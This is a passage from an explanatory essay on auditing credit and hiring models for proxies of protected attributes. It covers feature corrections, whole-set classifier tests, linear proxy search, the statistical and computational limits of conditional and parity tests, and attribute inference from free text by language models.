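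Sharma works for Upstart, which runs a lending marketplace. The company funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

### Correcting a flagged feature

Adding Sharma's correction, g(X′), to a flagged feature P does not change joint capacity, because a model with the other inputs can compute the correction and subtract it.

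For a linear model, this requires only a change of weights. Suppose the lender's score is 2·P + X₁, and the correction replaces P with P − 0.5·X₁. The lender retrains the model, which now gives the corrected feature a weight of 2 and raises the weight of X₁ from 1 to 2:

2·(P − 0.5·X₁) + 2·X₁ = 2·P + X₁.

Every applicant gets the same score as before, although the corrected feature may pass a test that P failed.

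A defender of the method could reply that a limited model may be unable to undo a complicated correction. A linear model, for example, cannot subtract the output of a neural network, so the correction could reduce what that model can infer. In Sharma's experiments, the correction came from a neural network or a large set of decision trees, and the lender's model was a set of 100 small trees, which could probably undo only part of the correction.

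This makes Sharma's accuracy results hard to interpret. Besides running simulations, Sharma tested the method on Californian census records, where the task was to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. With B = 3, the test flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race", because people without a high-school diploma were unusually likely to be in it.

| Version of the education column | Highest group share in any region | Gain in AUC over deleting the column |
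|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.29 | 0.010 |
| With strong random noise | 0.15 | 0.000 |
| Corrected by decision trees | 0.15 | 0.008 |

Noise and correction hide the group about equally well within the column, but only the corrected column still helps predict income. Sharma's explanation is that the correction preserves the useful signal. Another possibility is that the income model partly subtracts the correction, which it cannot do with the noise because the noise is not one of its inputs. In an example from Mnich and Rudnicki, one column equals the label plus random noise and a second column records that noise, so a model that receives both can recover the label exactly by subtracting.

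Sharma measured the capacity of the corrected column and the accuracy of the model, but these measurements can't distinguish between the two explanations. A better check would be to predict the group from all the inputs, before and after the correction, using the same type of model the lender uses.

The correction also depends on the kind of proxy that the test cannot find. The correction offsets P's association with the group by using information about the group in the other inputs, so the simulated data included two columns that were jointly related to the group.

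Sharma acknowledges that the framework covers only single features and leaves combinations of features to disparate-impact testing. US lenders no longer have a reason under Regulation B to do that testing.

### Predicting the attribute from all the inputs

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues proposed predicting T from all the other columns, as Gillis later did with mortgage applications. They scored the classifier by its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates for the two groups. Random guessing has a balanced error rate of 50%, regardless of the groups' sizes.

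They linked this figure to the 80% rule, a guideline from the US employment regulator. Under the rule, a hiring process has a disparate impact if it selects one group at no more than 80% of the rate of the other. Suppose an employer hires 40% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants, which is exactly 80%. The hiring decision can double as a guess about group membership, with everyone hired guessed to be in the majority and everyone rejected in the minority. This guess is wrong for 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, so its balanced error rate is 45%. In general, a process that breaks the rule and hires a share β of the minority gives a guess with a balanced error rate of at most

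1/2 − β/8.

If the best possible classifier has an error rate above 45%, then no model using these inputs could hire 40% or more of the minority and still break the rule. This covers models the employer has not yet built. The guarantee is harder to obtain when the employer hires few people. If it hires only 4% of the minority, the best classifier's error rate would have to exceed 49.5%.

The guarantee depends on having the best possible classifier. In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a simple form of naive Bayes. All three add up separate contributions from each feature, so none could predict T from P and X₁ better than chance in the XOR example. An auditor who relied on them would certify the data even though another model could recover T perfectly. Feldman and colleagues point out that a better classifier makes the test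 more sensitive, so advances in machine learning help auditors as well as lenders.

Weerts and colleagues recommend that the auditor use the same type of model as the lender. The test then finds the relationships that the lender's model can use, but the auditor has to repeat it whenever the lender changes to a more flexible type of model.

Feldman and colleagues also proposed a repair, which has the same weakness as Sharma's correction. The repair changes each column separately until both groups have the same distribution of values. In their illustration, a man with a test score of 500 and a woman with a score of 750 have the same rank within their own groups, so both receive a new score of 625. After the repair, no single column gives any information about the group. But in the XOR example, P and X₁ already have the same distribution in both groups, so the repair would leave them unchanged.

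Ceccon and colleagues have since shown why the result of a whole-set test matters in practice. They used logistic regression to predict the protected attribute in several standard datasets. Separately, they changed every favourable outcome in the disadvantaged group's training data to an unfavourable one, trained a model on the corrupted data and tested it on uncorrupted records. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups in how often the model correctly predicted a favourable outcome.

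| Dataset and attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap with original training data | Gap with corrupted training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Compas, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The model learned to apply the bias to the disadvantaged group when the inputs revealed the attribute well, but when they revealed it poorly, it could not separate the groups and the bias had much less effect on the gap. Five datasets are too few to establish a general relationship, but removing the columns most correlated with the attribute also weakened the effect within a dataset.

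An AUC of 0.93 does not show whether the information comes from one column or from many. A leave-one-out test does not settle this, because it misses columns that duplicate each other's information. Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly removed the column most correlated with the attribute until their classifier did no better than chance. This procedure finds the obvious proxies first, but with logistic regression it could stop while P and X₁ were still in the data.

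### Weighted sums in linear models

When the lender's model is linear, an auditor can find the combination as well as detect it. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, consider a model that predicts

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ.

In this test, a component of the model is a sum that includes some fraction of each term, from none to all. A component is a proxy if it is closely associated with T and has enough influence on the prediction, Ŷ. Association is the component's squared correlation with T, and influence is its variance divided by the variance of Ŷ.

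Because the fractions can vary continuously, the auditor can use standard optimisation methods to search for the most influential component above a chosen level of association, instead of trying every subset of features. In the experiments, this search took less than a second. A faster approximation never misses a proxy, but it can raise false alarms because it overstates influence, typically by a factor of three or four on one of the datasets.

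Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 features, none of which recorded race directly. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The strongest association between any single feature and this attribute was 0.73, but a component made from 58 of the features had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. An auditor who checked the features one at a time would have underestimated the strongest proxy in the model.

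The model's predictions had an association of 0.65, lower than the component's, because the rest of the model diluted it. Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied 14.5 times as much as the predictions did, but the other terms cancelled nearly all of that variation. It is debatable whether a proxy that the rest of the model cancels does any harm. The same difficulty arose with the program that computed P xor X₁ and then cancelled P.

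Their second test concerned a model that Chicago police used to estimate people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The researchers did not have the model, so they fitted a linear one that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. They found no component that had both an association with race of at least 0.04 and an influence above 0.05. This suggests that the linear part of the model contained only weak proxies, but it gives little evidence about the remaining 20% of the variation.

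Yeom and colleagues also considered proxies that include a feature the user is entitled to use, such as gang membership in the Chicago model. They excuse such a proxy only if it disappears when the permitted feature is removed and the combination is little more closely associated with T than the permitted feature is by itself. The second condition is needed for cases such as X₁ + X₂ = T, where X₁ is the permitted feature and X₂ is not associated with T. Removing X₁ leaves only X₂, which looks harmless. But if X₂ and T vary by the same amount, X₁ alone has an association of 0.5 with T, and adding X₂ raises it to 1. The second condition also applies to the employer in the earlier hiring example who subtracted ability from a biased coding test to recover gender.

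### The cost of searching combinations

For models that can use interactions, no comparable shortcut finds every proxy. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Computers can test this many, but even if none of the features had any connection to T, tests at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 25,000 pairs and 8.3 million triples by chance.

The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which requires more data. Suppose an auditor needs 1,000 records for an 80% chance of detecting a certain difference in a single planned test. Detecting a difference of the same size would take about 4,900 records when testing every pair and 6,500 when testing every triple. For triples, running so many tests is therefore usually a greater obstacle than getting the extra data the correction requires.

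Lack of data is a more serious problem when testing subgroups. Twenty yes-or-no features divide people into 1,048,576 subgroups, so a lender with 100,000 applicants would have nobody in more than 90% of them. The auditor could combine subgroups by ignoring some features, but if each feature can be yes, no or ignored, there are almost 3.5 billion ways to define a subgroup.

Weerts and colleagues suggest methods that search only part of this space, such as beam search. Beam search starts with the most promising single conditions, adds a second condition to each, keeps the best results and repeats. It could find the former boys' school, because attendance alone already makes an applicant more likely to be male. It could miss an XOR pair, because neither feature predicts the protected attribute on its own. Decision trees have the same difficulty.

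Mnich and Rudnicki instead tested every pair and triple of features. Scoring each pair as a unit would let a single informative feature among 1,000 make all 999 pairs that contain it look informative. So they measured how much information each feature added to the others in its set (its conditional mutual information) and kept only the most significant result for each feature.

A feature that appears in thousands of sets will score well in one of them by luck. Mnich and Rudnicki estimated the best score an irrelevant feature tends to get and compared every feature with that estimate. In their three-bit parity experiment, the search over pairs flagged two of the 300 irrelevant columns, and the search over triples flagged three. When they replaced the label with random values, neither search flagged anything. A search can therefore limit false alarms, at least when most columns are irrelevant,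 as the method assumes. Lending data may not meet this condition, since many ordinary financial features correlate with race.

### When the other inputs are continuous

Conditional tests have a further limit, which more computing power cannot remove. Shah and Peters (2018) proved this limit for continuous X′ in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. If a test keeps its rate of false alarms at or below 5% for every population in which P and T are independent given X′, its chance of detecting a real conditional association is also at most 5%, which is no better than raising an alarm at random.

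The reason is clearest when X′ is an exact measurement, such as income to many decimal places. No two applicants have the same income, so the auditor can never compare people who differ in P but share a value of X′. Any pattern in the records is also compatible with a population in which the later decimal places of income determine P, so that P adds nothing once income is known. The data alone cannot rule out such a population, even though it is absurd as a description of real incomes.

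The theorem does not apply when X′ has only a few possible values. If X′ has two, the auditor can test for an association within each and combine the results, so both the XOR and the language examples are testable. The theorem also does not apply to marginal associations, which an auditor can test reliably by shuffling the values of P among applicants many times and checking whether the association in the real data is stronger than those in the shuffled data.

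Dividing income into bands only partly controls for it. If P and T both depend on income, they may still be associated among people in the same band, because some of those people earn more than others. The auditor would then report a conditional association that would disappear after conditioning on exact income. Narrower bands reduce this error but leave fewer people in each.

The auditor has to assume something about the population, for example that P changes smoothly with income. Shah and Peters propose a test that makes the assumption easier to judge. The auditor predicts P and T separately from X′ and checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The test is valid if both predictions are accurate enough.

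This test would miss the XOR example. The best prediction of both P and T from X₁ is always 0.5. When X₁ = 0, P equals T, so the two errors have the same sign. When X₁ = 1, the errors have opposite signs, and the correlation over the whole population is zero. The same cancellation happens with language and immigrant status in the two equal countries. An auditor who chooses this test for its reliability therefore risks missing associations that change direction.

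### Parities in noisy data

Some joint proxies may take too much computation to find, even with unlimited records. Suppose T is the parity of an unknown subset of n random bits. If the data contain no errors, an auditor can find the subset quickly by solving a system of equations. But this involves adding records together, and errors accumulate in the sums. If one label in four is wrong, the sum of ten labels is right only 50.05% of the time.

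The obvious alternative is to try all 2ⁿ subsets and choose the one that fits best, but 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a faster method, whose running time grows as 2 to the power of a multiple of n/log n. That growth is still almost exponential, and the method needs a similarly large number of records. They also draw on an earlier proof that methods relying only on averages over the data, such as how often a feature and the label are both 1, can't learn parities efficiently. Many standard learning methods rely only on such averages.

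A whole-set test that finds nothing therefore cannot exclude a parity over many features. However, a proxy that is too hard for the auditor's classifier to learn is probably also too hard for the lender's model to learn by accident. That difficulty does not protect against someone who already knows the subset, such as an employee who constructed the columns. Both the classifier and the model could also learn short parities, because an exhaustive search over pairs or triples of features will find them if there are enough records.

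### Clues in text

A model that reads free text, such as a letter, a chat or a call transcript, has no list of features to search, and any word or phrase could be a clue to a protected attribute. *SPARC* (2026) describes an experiment by Staab and colleagues on 520 real Reddit profiles labelled with eight personal attributes. They found that language models could infer personal information from the text without having memorised it. *SPARC* extends this research to transcribed speech. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) showed that relatively simple models can also infer sensitive attributes from Reddit comments.

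Some clues reveal an attribute on their own, while others do so only in combination. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) includes a test message whose writer misses Sunday breakfasts in Ankara with their parents but thinks Istanbul is great. The answer key lists Ankara as the writer's birthplace and Istanbul as their home. Neither city's name alone would establish both facts, so the combination reveals the move. The clues to the country are redundant, because deleting both names would still leave a reference to menemen, a Turkish egg dish. The harder messages in the collection are generally longer and reveal more attributes.

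Tools that check one detail at a time are poorly suited to finding joint proxies. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that people sometimes remove sensitive details from their messages to language models by hand but find it tedious, and that browser extensions can highlight possible disclosures. An extension that checks each detail separately could easily miss a set of details that look harmless but together identify someone. Redacting a fixed list of categories has a similar limit, as the Californian police reports showed.

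Researchers therefore use a form of the whole-set test. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), a language model tries to infer the writer's attributes from the meaning, context and style of a text. It then does the same for an anonymised version, with the same instructions, and the difference shows how much the anonymisation concealed. Sharma suggests that lenders could screen text in a similar way, using a classifier to estimate group membership from everything an applicant wrote and rewriting the text if the classifier's confidence is too high. They might rewrite it in a standard dialect, for example, but Sharma notes that researchers have not thoroughly tested whether this preserves the meaning.

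The test result depends on the model and instructions used to guess the attributes. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the attacker's task as choosing the model and instructions that recover the most attributes across all users. An auditor who tries only one model with one set of instructions therefore gets a lower bound on what can be inferred from the text, and a text that passes may fail when a better model becomes available.
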